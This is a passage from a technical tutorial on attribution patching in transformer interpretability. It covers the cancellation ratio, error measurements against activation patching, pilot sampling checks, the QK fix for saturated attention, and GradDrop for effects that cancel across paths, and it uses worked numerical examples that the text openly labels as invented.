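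Three invented components, each with two prompt pairs, show why the screen takes absolute values before averaging, although the definition of importance takes them afterwards:

| Component | Exact effects | Importance | Estimates | Average first, then absolute value | Absolute value first, then average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +3, −1 | 1 | +1.5, −1.4 | 0.05 | 1.45 |
| Q | +0.4, +0.4 | 0.4 | +0.4, +0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
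| R | +2, −2 | 0 | +2, −2 | 0 | 2 |

P is the most important component. Its estimates have the right signs, but one is too small and the other too large, so they almost cancel. Averaging the estimates before taking absolute values would rank P well below Q, and we might never verify it. Taking absolute values first ranks P above Q, but it also puts R at the top of the list, and verification will show that R's average effect is zero.

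Kramár and colleagues measure how much a component's exact effects cancel across prompt pairs with the *cancellation ratio*:

$$\text{CR}(n) = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum I(n; x^{\text{clean}}, x^{\text{noise}})\right|}{\sum \left|I(n; x^{\text{clean}}, x^{\text{noise}})\right|}$$

Both sums run over all prompt pairs. The ratio is 0 if every effect has the same sign, as for Q, and 1 if the effects cancel completely, as for R. For P it is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Rearranging the formula shows that importance equals the average absolute effect multiplied by 1 − CR. So even with perfect estimates, the screen would overrate P by a factor of two.

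The ratio also shows when averaging first is risky. If each estimate is off by up to 10 percent of its own effect, the errors can shift the average by up to 10 percent of the average absolute effect. For a component with a ratio of 0.9, that equals its whole importance, so the errors could reduce its score to zero. Kramár and colleagues found that effects often cancelled across their 120 indirect object prompt pairs, but they did not measure how many false negatives the order of operations prevents.

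Taking absolute values before averaging does not raise the score of a component that matters on only one prompt pair. If its effect is 6 on one pair and 0 on the other 119, the result is 0.05 in either order, so both its rank and its importance are low. A component that responds to one name can have effects that cancel, because each of the six names is the right answer in 20 of the 120 pairs and the competing name in another 20. If its effect is +3 when "Michael" is the right answer, −3 when "Michael" is the competing name and 0 otherwise, its score is 1 but its importance is 0. It will rank high in the screen and then fail verification over the whole set. To find components like these, a researcher can also sort by each component's largest estimate on any pair, which needs no further runs.

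### How far the estimates are from exact effects

Kramár and colleagues compared rankings and gave no evidence on how closely the sizes of the estimates match the exact effects. *When Attribution Patching Lies* did measure this, for attention heads on 14 combinations of model and task. The tasks were indirect object identification, completing a fact, and "greater-than", in which the model has to continue a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The table gives the average error of uncorrected attribution patching on the five heads with the largest exact effects:

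| Model | Indirect object | Greater-than | Factual completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 18% | 44% | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22% | 36% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15% | – | 42% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 7% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 20% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | – | 61% |

The errors depend more on the task than on model size. The lowest error, 7 percent, is also the least certain because it comes from the greater-than task, which needs each two-digit number to be a single token, and Gemma's tokenizer splits these numbers.

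These percentages are the average error divided by the range of exact effects, from the lowest to the highest. If the effects run from −1 to +4, the range is 5, and an average error of 1 is 20 percent. The same error is 25 percent of the effect of a head whose effect is 4, and 80 percent if the head's effect is 1.25. Because some heads have almost no effect, the range is at least as large as any single effect, so the error looks smaller than it would as a percentage of a head's own effect.

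The typical head has a much smaller error. In the same paper, the median relative error over all heads and prompts was 4 to 7 percent in four models. For neurons it was 4 to 6 percent after the activation function, but 33 to 35 percent before it. For the residual stream it was 42 to 45 percent. *RelP* (2025), which proposes a modified backward pass, also compared attribution patching with activation patching on indirect object identification in eight models. In GPT-2 Small, its method improved on attribution patching most for the residual stream and MLP outputs, including the first MLP layer, where Nanda had also found poor agreement.

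A screen can tolerate large errors if they leave the order of the components roughly intact. *When Attribution Patching Lies* measures agreement in order with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of heads that both methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranged from 0.35 for Pythia-410M on indirect object identification to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on factual completion. Ignoring ties, the two methods agreed on 67.5 percent of pairs in the first case and 86 percent in the second. The highest agreement was on a task where the errors on the top five heads averaged 52 percent of the range.

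Kendall's τ weights every pair of heads equally, so it also counts swaps between heads that hardly matter. Pythia-410M had the lowest τ, but its ranking scored nearly perfect on a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list. For a search with a fixed budget, the number of important heads near the top is more useful. On nine combinations of model and task, the estimated top five contained between 31 and 88 percent of the true top five, with less than half on all three factual tasks.

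A search normally verifies more than five heads, so it can still find heads that the screen ranks somewhat too low. In GPT-2 Small, head 11 in layer 4 helps detect that a name appears twice. Its exact effect was 0.77, the seventh largest of 144, but its estimated effect was only 0.17, which ranked 27th. A search would have to verify at least the top 27 heads to find it.

The agreement can also break down almost completely. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* recorded how two robot-control models responded to altered instructions, using 10,000 steps from recorded demonstrations. It patched the output of the attention block in selected layers and compared the measured effects with the estimates:

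| Model | Pearson correlation | Spearman rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |

Neither correlation for π0.5 was statistically significant. The worst errors were for instructions with a reversed direction, such as "left" changed to "right", where the estimates had the wrong sign. In four layers, the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the exact effects were between about −0.05 and −0.35. Leaving out these instructions raised the rank correlation only to 0.25, which was still not significant, so they do not explain the whole failure.

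The paper does not establish why the models differ. In π0.5, the part that generates movements shares its attention layers with the part that reads the instruction, whereas GR00T passes this information through separate layers. However, the models also differ in other ways. Component size does not obviously explain the difference either, since Nanda found good agreement for the outputs of whole attention layers in GPT-2 Small. The study did not patch individual heads or neurons, so its result does not show whether screening those in π0.5 would fail. It does show that good agreement in one model is weak evidence about another, even when the components, task and metric are the same.

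### A pilot check on a new model

Kramár and colleagues advise checking the accuracy of attribution patching before relying on it in settings unlike the ones they tested. One way that takes little compute is to run activation patching on a few dozen components from across the ranking and compare the results with the estimates.

Checking only the top-ranked components, which the search will patch anyway, can reveal estimates that are too large but not false negatives, which are further down the list. If saturation put a hundred important neurons at the bottom of the ranking, the estimates for the top thousand could still match their measured patching effects perfectly.

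Zhang and colleagues found that errors for the components with the largest estimates can differ even from typical errors for components with smaller ones. When they shifted all the other estimates by the median error of the top components, the average error increased in eight of nine combinations of model and task. It nearly doubled on indirect object identification in Gemma-2-9B.

Their sampling method works well for a pilot. They sort the components by the absolute size of the estimate, divide the list into eight equal groups, and draw the same number at random from each. They then use the measurements to correct the remaining estimates. Samples of 32 or 64 improved the correction more than samples of 16, but 128 brought no consistent further gain. These sizes are a reasonable guide for a pilot too, although a pilot is meant to judge whether the screen is usable, not to correct its estimates.

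Before dividing the list, the researcher should remove components that cannot have an effect. In the running example, GPT-2 Small has 516,096 combinations of neuron and position, but only 184,320 are at positions where the two prompts can differ. Without this step, five of the eight groups would contain only neurons with an effect of exactly zero. The pilot would waste most of its runs, and the agreement would look better than it is.

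Suppose that two models each have 720 candidate heads, and that a pilot patches four from each group of 90, which takes 32 forward passes per prompt pair. The threshold for an important head is 0.35 logits. The table shows invented results, with the largest exact effect found in each group:

| Rank by estimate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–90 | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 91–180 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 181–270 | 0.06 | 0.41 |
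| 271–360 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 361–450 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 451–540 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| 541–630 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 631–720 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

In model A, the exact effects fall along with the estimates, and no head below rank 90 comes close to the threshold, so the screen is usable even if the sizes of the estimates are wrong. In model B, 2 of the 28 heads sampled from below rank 90 are above the threshold. If that share holds for all 630 heads below that rank, about 45 important heads are outside the top 90. The sample is small, so the true number could be anywhere from about 6 to 150, but this ranking is still not a safe basis for choosing which heads to verify. The researcher could try smaller components, a different metric or a corrected estimate, but with only 720 heads, it would be simplest to patch them all.

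A rank correlation between the estimates and the exact effects is a useful summary if both are absolute values averaged over the same prompt pairs. With 32 components, the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 0.80 to 0.95 for a measured correlation of 0.9, and roughly −0.26 to 0.43 for a correlation of 0.1. A pilot of this size is therefore enough to distinguish a model like GR00T from one like π0.5, but not a good screen from a slightly better one. The correlation can be high even when one low-ranked component has a large effect, so it is worth looking at the individual results as well.

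A good pilot result does not rule out false negatives. None of the 28 heads sampled from below rank 90 in model A was important, but this only shows, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than about 10 percent of the heads below that rank are important, which could still be around 60 heads. A pilot is almost useless for detecting rare false negatives among neurons. If 20 of the 161,280 neurons in the lower seven groups of GPT-2 Small were important, a sample of 28 would have about a 1 in 290 chance of including any of them.

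## Correcting for saturated attention

A researcher can prevent some false negatives by correcting estimates that go wrong for a known reason. When Kramár and colleagues compared estimated and exact rankings, many of the worst false negatives were the queries and keys of attention heads. They attribute these errors to saturation. When one position already has nearly all of a head's attention weight, the softmax is almost flat, so the gradient there predicts almost no change, however large the patch. Their correction, the *QK fix*, computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model.

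### Why the gradient is almost zero

Take one attention head at one position, and let $s_k$ be its score for position $k$. The softmax gives position $k$ the weight $\alpha_k = e^{s_k} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$. When one score $s_t$ changes slightly, the weights change at these rates:

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_t}{\partial s_t} = \alpha_t(1-\alpha_t), \qquad \frac{\partial \alpha_k}{\partial s_t} = -\alpha_t\alpha_k \quad (k \neq t).$$

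If one attention weight is 0.9975, the others share the remaining 0.0025, so no weight can change at a rate above 0.0025 with respect to any score. Such small gradients are also a problem in training, and *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) proposes multiplying the softmax output by its input to preserve more of the gradient.

Patching a single key changes only one score for each query that can attend to it. The other scores stay the same, so the weight on that position depends on a single variable:

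$$\alpha_t = \sigma(d_t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d_t}}, \qquad d_t = s_t - \log \sum_{k \neq t} e^{s_k}.$$

Here $d_t$ is the log-odds of the weight, $\log\big(\alpha_t/(1-\alpha_t)\big)$, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Changing the score changes the log-odds by the same amount.

Suppose the clean log-odds are 6. The weight is then 0.9975, about 400 times the weight on all other positions combined, and the slope is 0.0025. A patch that lowers the log-odds by 8 reduces the weight to 0.12, a fall of 0.88. The linear estimate is a fall of 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02, which is too small by a factor of about 45. Other starting points and patches give different errors:

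| Clean log-odds | Change in log-odds | Clean weight | Weight after patch | Exact change | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −1 | 0.9975 | 0.9933 | −0.004 | −0.002 |
| 6 | −4 | 0.9975 | 0.8808 | −0.117 | −0.010 |
| 6 | −8 | 0.9975 | 0.1192 | −0.878 | −0.020 |
| −6 | +8 | 0.0025 | 0.8808 | +0.878 | +0.020 |
| −2 | +8 | 0.1192 | 0.9975 | +0.878 | +0.840 |
| 0 | −8 | 0.5000 | 0.0003 | −0.500 | −2.000 |

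A head that ignores a position on the clean prompt, with log-odds of −6, is as badly saturated as one that attends only to that position. The estimate is good when the patch starts at −2 and ends at 6, the reverse of the worked example, so a component can be saturated under noising but not under denoising. The estimate in the last row is too large. It predicts that a weight of 0.5 will fall by 2, although a weight can't go below zero. An overestimate like this can produce a false positive.

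How much a change in attention matters depends on what the head copies from each position. Write $g_k$ for the gradient of the metric with respect to the weight $\alpha_k$. Combining it with the rates above gives the gradient on a score, which *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) derives in the same form for the training loss:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_t} = \alpha_t\Big(g_t - \sum_k \alpha_k g_k\Big).$$

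The bracket is the difference between $g_t$ and the weighted average of $g$ over all positions. When position $t$ has nearly all the weight, this average is almost equal to $g_t$, so the difference is almost zero.

### Correcting the queries

Patching a query can change the head's scores for every position at once. For each query, Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights from the noise query and the clean keys, subtract the clean weights, and multiply the differences by the gradient on the weights:

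$$\hat{I}_{\text{QK}}(\text{query}) = \sum_k \big(\alpha_k^{\text{patch}} - \alpha_k\big)\, g_k.$$

The query comes from the noise run and the keys come from the clean run. The backward pass already computes $g_k$ before it reaches the queries and keys, so the correction only requires recomputing the scores and the softmax.

In the running example, the Name Mover Head in layer 9 can attend to "John" or "Mary" in the first clause. The keys at those positions are the same on both prompts, but the query at the last position can differ. Suppose all the attention goes to these two names. With invented numbers, suppose the clean query gives "Mary" a score 6 higher than "John", and the noise query gives "Mary" a score 2 lower than "John". Suppose also that the gradient of the logit difference is +1 with respect to the attention weight on "Mary" and −1 with respect to the weight on "John".

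The weight on "Mary" falls by 0.878 and the weight on "John" rises by the same amount, so the corrected estimate is −0.878 − 0.878 = −1.76 logits. The ordinary estimate is −0.04 logits. With a threshold of 0.35 logits, this query looks negligible under the ordinary estimate, but the corrected estimate is five times the threshold in magnitude.

### Correcting the keys

The query at a key's own position and the queries at all later positions use that key. Patching it can therefore change the head's attention at many positions, and the corrected estimate adds up the results:

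$$\hat{I}_{\text{QK}}(\text{key } t) = \sum_{q \geq t} \sum_{k \leq q} \big(\alpha_{qk}^{(t)} - \alpha_{qk}\big)\, g_{qk}.$$

Here $\alpha_{qk}$ is the attention weight from query position $q$ to key position $k$, and $\alpha_{qk}^{(t)}$ is the same weight after patching key $t$.

The direct method patches each key in turn and recomputes all the weights for every query that uses it. With $T$ keys, up to $T$ queries for each key and up to $T$ weights for each query, the work grows as $T^3$. This is practical on the 14-token prompt, where it requires recomputing about 1,000 weights per head. A 1,024-token prompt requires 358 million weights per head, compared with 525,000 in an ordinary forward pass.

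Kramár and colleagues avoid most of this work by using a property of the softmax. Take one query and drop the subscript $q$. The ratio between two weights depends only on their own scores, so changing $s_t$ leaves the other weights in the same proportions to each other. If the weight on position $t$ goes from $\alpha_t$ to $\alpha'_t$, the other positions share $1 - \alpha'_t$ instead of $1 - \alpha_t$:

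$$\alpha'_k = \alpha_k\, \frac{1 - \alpha'_t}{1 - \alpha_t} \quad (k \neq t).$$

Now define

$$c_t = \frac{\alpha'_t - \alpha_t}{1 - \alpha_t}.$$

Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives a change of $-c_t\alpha_k$ at every other position and $c_t(1-\alpha_t)$ at position $t$. Let $e_t$ be the one-hot vector for position $t$, with a 1 there and zeros everywhere else. The whole vector of changes is then

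$$\alpha' - \alpha = c_t\,(e_t - \alpha),$$

and multiplying it by the gradient gives this query's contribution to the estimate:

$$\sum_k (\alpha'_k - \alpha_k)\, g_k = c_t\Big(g_t - \sum_k \alpha_k g_k\Big).$$

The sum on the right is the same for every key, so the program computes it once per query. For each key, it then needs only the new weight on that key's position, $\alpha'_t = \sigma(d_t + \Delta s_t)$, where $\Delta s_t$ is the change in score. The number of steps therefore grows with the number of query–key pairs, or $T^2$, as in ordinary attention.

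Suppose the attention weights are 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, and patching the first key lowers its weight to 0.4. The other two positions then share 0.6 instead of 0.1. They keep their ratio of four to one, so their weights become 0.48 and 0.12. The formula gives $c_t = -0.5/0.1 = -5$ and changes of −5 × (0.1, −0.08, −0.02) = (−0.5, +0.4, +0.1), which match the actual changes. If the gradients on the three weights are 1, −1 and 0, the corrected estimate is −0.9, compared with −0.42 for the ordinary one.

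For a single query, the ordinary estimate is $\alpha_t \Delta s_t$ times the same bracket. The QK fix therefore multiplies it by

$$\frac{\alpha'_t - \alpha_t}{\alpha_t(1-\alpha_t)\,\Delta s_t},$$

which is the exact change in the weight divided by the linear estimate of that change. This factor is about 45 when the log-odds go from 6 to −2, and 0.25 when they go from 0 to −8. It is always positive, so the fix cannot reverse the sign of one query's contribution. It can reverse the sign of a key's total, because it rescales the contributions from different queries by different amounts.

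Dividing by $1 - \alpha_t$ fails when the weight $\alpha_t$ rounds to exactly 1. This happens when its log-odds are above about 17 in 32-bit arithmetic, or above about 6.2 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many language models use. The division therefore fails for the most saturated heads, which need the correction most. Kramár and colleagues give an algorithm that avoids the problem by computing the log-odds directly from the scores and working with logarithms of the weights.

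### Cost and evidence

Correcting the queries takes about as much compute as the attention calculations in one forward pass, and correcting the keys takes no more than that. A forward pass also runs the MLP layers, so the two corrections together take less than two forward passes per prompt pair. They raise the screen's total from about four passes per pair to fewer than six, however many queries and keys the model has. For 120 prompt pairs, the corrections add fewer than 240 passes to a search that uses 120,000 to verify 1,000 components.

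The corrections need more memory because the program has to store the attention weights and their gradients. For a 1,024-token prompt in GPT-2 Small, each of these arrays has 151 million entries. Fast attention code usually avoids storing them, so the researcher may have to switch to a slower version for the screen.

Kramár and colleagues tested the fix on Pythia-12B with a pair of prompts. The model had to name the country of a city, which was Barcelona in the clean prompt and Beijing in the noise prompt. They plotted each attention component's rank by exact effect against its rank by estimate, and coloured each query and key by the largest change that patching it caused in any attention weight. Ordinary attribution patching produced many pronounced false negatives, especially among queries and keys, and many of these had large changes in attention. The QK fix greatly reduced the number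 of false negatives. Adding GradDrop, a correction for effects that cancel, made a smaller difference.

The colours alone are weak evidence for saturation, since a patch that greatly changes a head's attention is more likely to have a large effect anyway. The improvement from the fix is stronger evidence, because the fix changes only how the estimate treats the softmax. But the plots cover one model and one prompt pair, and the paper does not give the number of false negatives before and after the fix.

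Nanda's comparison in GPT-2 Small found that ordinary estimates for queries and keys agreed well with exact effects. That is consistent with this result, because saturation depends on how sharply a head attends on a given prompt, and a few saturated heads would hardly affect the overall agreement. In a new model, a researcher can compute both the ordinary and corrected rankings, then use the pilot to test some of the queries and keys that rise most under the correction. If their exact effects are large, the ordinary estimates were too low.

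### Saturated neurons on edges

Activation functions in the MLP layers also have flat regions. A search over neurons can avoid them by using each neuron's value after the activation function. This doesn't help a search over edges, because the estimate for an edge into a neuron still uses the slope of that neuron's activation function.

Kramár and colleagues propose a correction similar to the QK fix. Let $z$ be the clean input to the activation function $\phi$ of neuron $n_2$, and let $\Delta z$ be the linear estimate of how much patching the edge from $n_1$ changes that input. The corrected estimate recomputes the neuron's output and multiplies the change by the gradient on that output:

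$$\hat{I}_{\text{MLP}}(n_1 \to n_2) = \big(\phi(z + \Delta z) - \phi(z)\big)\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n_2}.$$

Suppose an earlier component feeds into component 3 of the toy model, and patching the edge raises the input from −0.2 to 0.8. The activation function is flat at −0.2, so the ordinary estimate for the edge is zero. The corrected version recomputes the output, which rises from 0 to 0.8, and multiplies the change by the slope of −3. This gives −2.4, which is the exact effect.

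This takes no extra multiplications when each neuron is a separate component. When each component is a whole MLP layer, the program has to calculate the change in every neuron's input. In GPT-2 Small, an edge between two MLP layers then takes 3,072 times as many multiplications. The total rises by much less because edges into queries, keys and values outnumber edges into MLP layers by 36 to one.

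The QK fix also works for edges that end at a query or key, but it takes more computation there because the program has to calculate how each earlier component changes the scores between that query or key and the other positions. For these edges, Kramár and colleagues' formula gives 7.5 times as many multiplications on the 14-token prompt in GPT-2 Small, and about 107 times as many on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. They find that correcting whole MLP layers adds substantial computation for short prompts but little for long ones. They calculated how much computation both corrections need for edges but did not test how much either improves the estimates.

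### Errors that remain

If a head's values stay the same, exact attention weights give an exact output. The corrected estimate for a query therefore equals the attribution patching estimate for replacing the head's output with the output the noise query would produce. Everything after the head's output is still approximated linearly, including layer normalization, the later attention and MLP layers, and the final softmax if the metric is a log probability. *When Attribution Patching Lies* argues that most of the error comes from this later part of the model. Its error figures for heads do not show how much the QK fix helps, because the paper left AtP\* out of the comparison on the grounds that AtP\* works on components of a different size.

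Even with the QK fix, saturation in a later head can cause a false negative for an earlier one. In GPT-2 Small, heads in layers 7 and 8 influence the Name Mover Heads by changing their queries. Suppose one of these earlier heads causes the whole change in the Name Mover's query in the invented example. Patching the earlier head's output would then shift the Name Mover's attention by the same amount, and that shift alone has an effect of −1.76 logits. But the estimate for this path is only −0.04, with or without the fix, because the fix recomputes a softmax only for the queries and keys that feed directly into it. A researcher who finds the Name Mover's query in the corrected ranking can look for the earlier head by applying the edge version of the fix to the connections into that query.

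The gradient on a score can also be tiny without saturation. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe one cause, which they call attention self-repair. If a head gives two positions a weight of 0.5 each and their values are identical, lowering one score moves attention to the other position and the head's output stays the same. Activation patching also finds no effect from changing that score alone, so an estimate of zero is correct, and the QK fix leaves it at zero. But lowering both scores would move attention to positions with different values, which could have a large effect. Edin and colleagues found self-repair in every input they examined, averaging 65 to 1,200 cases per input depending on the model and dataset.

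To detect these cases, their method, GIM, recomputes the softmax during the backward pass with all the scores divided by 2. This spreads the attention over more positions and approximates the effect of changing several scores together. GIM also changes how gradients pass through layer normalization and multiplications. But verification patches one component at a time, so a screen based on GIM would predict a different quantity from the one verification measures. *When Attribution Patching Lies* found that GIM was significantly less accurate than ordinary attribution patching for single heads on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task.

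### When to leave the fix out

The QK fix changes only the estimates for queries and keys, so it does not affect a screen of values, head outputs or neurons. These components also need correction less. A head's output depends linearly on its values, and in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correcting for curvature reduced the error by only 2 to 7 percent for neurons taken after the activation function, compared with 56 to 67 percent for neurons taken before it.

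The fix is also unnecessary when exact patching is feasible. The running example has 1,440 queries and keys at the five positions where the prompts differ, and it is easy to run that many forward passes on GPT-2 Small. For larger searches over a set of prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend attribution patching with the QK fix for attention components and without it for neurons. For a single prompt pair, they recommend AtP\*, which adds GradDrop, because cancellation between positive and negative effects along different paths is more likely to cause false negatives when there are no other prompts to average over.

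## Correcting for effects that cancel

Cancellation between paths causes false negatives that the QK fix does not prevent. When a component's positive and negative effects nearly cancel, its total effect is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in either can reduce the estimate to almost nothing. To correct for this, Kramár and colleagues devised *GradDrop*, which blocks the gradient through one layer at a time so that the opposing effects do not always cancel.

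### Direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) discusses a birth-control pill that may cause blood clots. Pregnancy makes clots more likely too, so the pill also reduces the risk by preventing pregnancies. The pill's own action on the blood is its *direct effect*, and its action through fewer pregnancies is an *indirect effect*. A trial that only counts clots measures the sum of the two, which could be close to zero even if both effects are large.

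In a transformer, a component's direct effect travels along the residual stream to the final logits without passing through any later layer. Its indirect effect passes through at least one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define the direct effect by patching the component while holding all the others, written $\mathbf{m}$, at their clean values:

$$I^{\text{direct}}(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(n \leftarrow n(x^{\text{noise}}),\ \mathbf{m} \leftarrow \mathbf{m}(x^{\text{clean}})))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}})\big).$$

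Only components at the last position can affect the prediction directly, because components at earlier positions can influence it only through later attention layers. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures the direct effect by swapping the component's output in the residual stream just before the final layer normalization. This takes very little compute because the later layers have already run. The paper then subtracts the direct effect from the total effect to get the indirect effect.

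From here on, the indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect, so the two parts always add up to the total. Pearl instead defines the indirect effect as the result of leaving the component unchanged while changing everything downstream as if the component had been patched. With that definition, the parts are guaranteed to add up only in linear models. Suppose the metric is $a \times m$, where a later component $m$ copies $a$, and a patch changes $a$ from 1 to 0. The total effect is −1, but changing only $a$ gives −1 and changing only $m$ gives −1, so the parts sum to −2.

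The two often have opposite signs. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, McGrath and colleagues found late MLP layers that lower the logit of whichever token currently has the highest one. When a patch removes an attention layer's contribution to that logit, these MLP layers lower it less, which offsets part of the loss. When the patched attention layer was in the middle of the model, these MLP layers and backup attention layers together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

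### How a small error becomes a large one

Suppose patching a component has a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, so the true total is 0.10. The direct path passes only through the final layer normalization, so the gradient gives an almost exact estimate of the direct effect if the metric is a logit difference. The indirect path also passes through softmaxes and activation functions. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 percent, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

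In general, an error of a fraction $\varepsilon$ in the indirect effect changes the estimated total by $\varepsilon I^{\text{indirect}}$. As a share of the true total, the error is

$$\varepsilon\, \frac{I^{\text{indirect}}}{I^{\text{direct}} + I^{\text{indirect}}}.$$

In this example, the cancellation multiplies the error by nine. If the indirect effect offset only 70 percent of the direct effect, the factor would be 2.3. The same 10 percent error would then give an estimate of 0.23 instead of 0.30, which would hardly affect the ranking.

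Even when the effects nearly cancel, most errors do not produce a false negative. In the example, overstating the indirect effect by 5 percent gives an estimate of 0.055. Overstating it by 20 percent gives −0.08, which has the wrong sign but almost the right magnitude. Understating it by 10 percent gives 0.19, which is too large. The estimate's magnitude falls below a fifth of the true value only if the gradient overstates the indirect effect by between 9 and 13 percent. Few components will have an error in this narrow range, but a model with millions of neurons can still contain some.

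### How GradDrop works

An ordinary backward pass adds up a component's influence along all paths, so a small gradient may mean that the component has little influence or that large influences cancel. One could rank components by their direct effects instead, but this would miss every component at an earlier position. GradDrop keeps the indirect effects and removes them one layer at a time:

1. Run the clean and noise prompts and store the activations, as for ordinary attribution patching.
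2. Run a backward pass from the metric, but set the gradient to zero at the output that layer 1 adds to the residual stream, at every position.
3. Multiply the resulting gradients by the activation differences to get a new estimate for every component.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other layers, using the same stored activations.
5. For each component, average the absolute values of the $L$ estimates and multiply by $L/(L-1)$.

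Here a layer consists of an attention layer and its MLP layer, so GPT-2 Small has 12. Setting the gradient to zero has the same effect on the estimate as holding the layer's output at its clean value while the rest of the model responds to the patch. Averaged over prompt pairs, the score is

$$\hat{c}_{\text{AtP+GD}}(n) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat{I}_{\ell}(n; x^{\text{clean}}, x^{\text{noise}})\big|\right],$$

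where $\hat{I}_{\ell}$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ dropped. The sum has $L$ terms, but dropping the component's own layer removes all of its influence, so that term is always zero. Dividing by $L-1$ keeps this zero from lowering the score.

Suppose the component in the example is in layer 3 of a ten-layer model, and its whole indirect effect passes through layer 8. Dropping layer 3 gives an estimate of 0. Dropping layer 8 leaves only the direct effect, so the estimate is 1.00. Dropping any of the other eight layers leaves the estimate at 0.01. The score is (0 + 1.00 + 8 × 0.01)/9 = 0.12, compared with an ordinary estimate of 0.01.

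The score is close to the true effect of 0.10 only by coincidence. In a model with 36 layers, the same component would score (1.00 + 34 × 0.01)/35 = 0.04. That is still almost four times the ordinary estimate, but GradDrop corrects less in deeper models because one large term has less weight in the average.

Three other components in the ten-layer model show what GradDrop does when the ordinary estimate is already correct. Any indirect effect again passes through one later layer.

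| Component | Direct effect | Indirect effect | True total | Ordinary estimate | GradDrop score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling, with an error | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Direct effect only | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Indirect effect only | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Exact cancellation | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |

The last component is a false positive because patching it does not change the metric, so verification will rule it out. It may still interest a researcher who wants to know which components contribute to the output before later layers compensate. Kramár and colleagues count finding such components as a possible side benefit of GradDrop.

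Two checks can catch programming errors. When the program drops a component's own layer, the component's estimate should be exactly zero. A component in the last layer has no later layers to act through, so its score should equal the absolute value of its ordinary estimate.

### The argument from paths

Kramár and colleagues explain GradDrop by splitting the gradient into separate paths. At each later layer, a path either goes through the layer or skips it along the residual stream, so the set $s$ of layers it goes through identifies the path. The empty set is the direct path. A component in layer 3 of a ten-layer model has seven later layers and therefore $2^7 = 128$ paths. The ordinary estimate is the sum over all of them, and dropping layer $\ell$ removes the paths that go through it:

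$$\hat{I} = \sum_{s} \hat{I}^{s}, \qquad \hat{I}_{\ell} = \sum_{s:\, \ell \notin s} \hat{I}^{s}.$$

They set three requirements for the score. It should not be much smaller than the ordinary estimate, because that would create new false negatives. It should rarely be much larger, because false positives use up verification runs. But it should be much larger when cancellation has made the ordinary estimate too small.

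**Not much smaller.** Suppose that $k$ later layers carry some of the component's effect. Dropping any of the $L-1-k$ layers that don't, apart from the component's own, leaves the estimate unchanged, so

$$\text{score} \geq \frac{L-1-k}{L-1}\,|\hat{I}|.$$

With 36 layers and $k = 5$, the score is at least 86 percent of the ordinary estimate. The proven inequality is useful only if $k$ is small. Kramár and colleagues assume that it usually is, citing earlier research on residual networks. The results of McGrath and colleagues partly support this assumption. When they replaced an attention layer's output, most later attention layers contributed almost the same amount to the model's output as before, but the contributions of many MLP layers shrank.

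**Rarely much larger.** No dropped estimate can exceed the sum of the absolute path estimates, which gives an upper bound:

$$\text{score} \leq \frac{L-1-k}{L-1}\,|\hat{I}| + \frac{k}{L-1}\sum_{s}|\hat{I}^{s}|.$$

Kramár and colleagues also prove that, with the same numbers, the score can be three times the ordinary estimate only if the absolute values of the path estimates add up to at least 15 times the ordinary estimate. They think such heavy cancellation is generally unlikely, but they do not measure how often it happens.

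**Larger under cancellation.** Suppose that every indirect path goes through exactly one later layer. Dropping each layer in turn then removes each indirect path once, so the changes add up to the whole estimated indirect effect. If that effect is large, at least some of the changes must be large too. Writing $\hat{I}^{\text{direct}}$ for the estimate along the direct path, Kramár and colleagues' argument gives

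$$\text{score} \geq \frac{|\hat{I}^{\text{direct}}|}{L-1} + \frac{L-2k-2}{L-1}\,|\hat{I}|.$$

For the worked example, the right-hand side is 0.118, just below the actual score of 0.12.

The proof does not cover paths that go through several layers, because their contributions can offset one another. Kramár and colleagues call this possible but "intuitively unlikely". GradDrop could fail, for example, in a hypothetical model where the direct path contributes 1.00, the path through layer 6 alone −0.99, the path through layer 8 alone −0.99, and the path through both +0.99. The ordinary estimate is the sum, 0.01. Dropping layer 6 removes −0.99 and +0.99, which leaves the estimate at 0.01, and dropping layer 8 does the same, so the GradDrop score is also 0.01. This would happen if either layer could cancel the direct effect alone, and layer 8 did so only when layer 6 had not. Such a case is plausible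 because language models do contain backup mechanisms.

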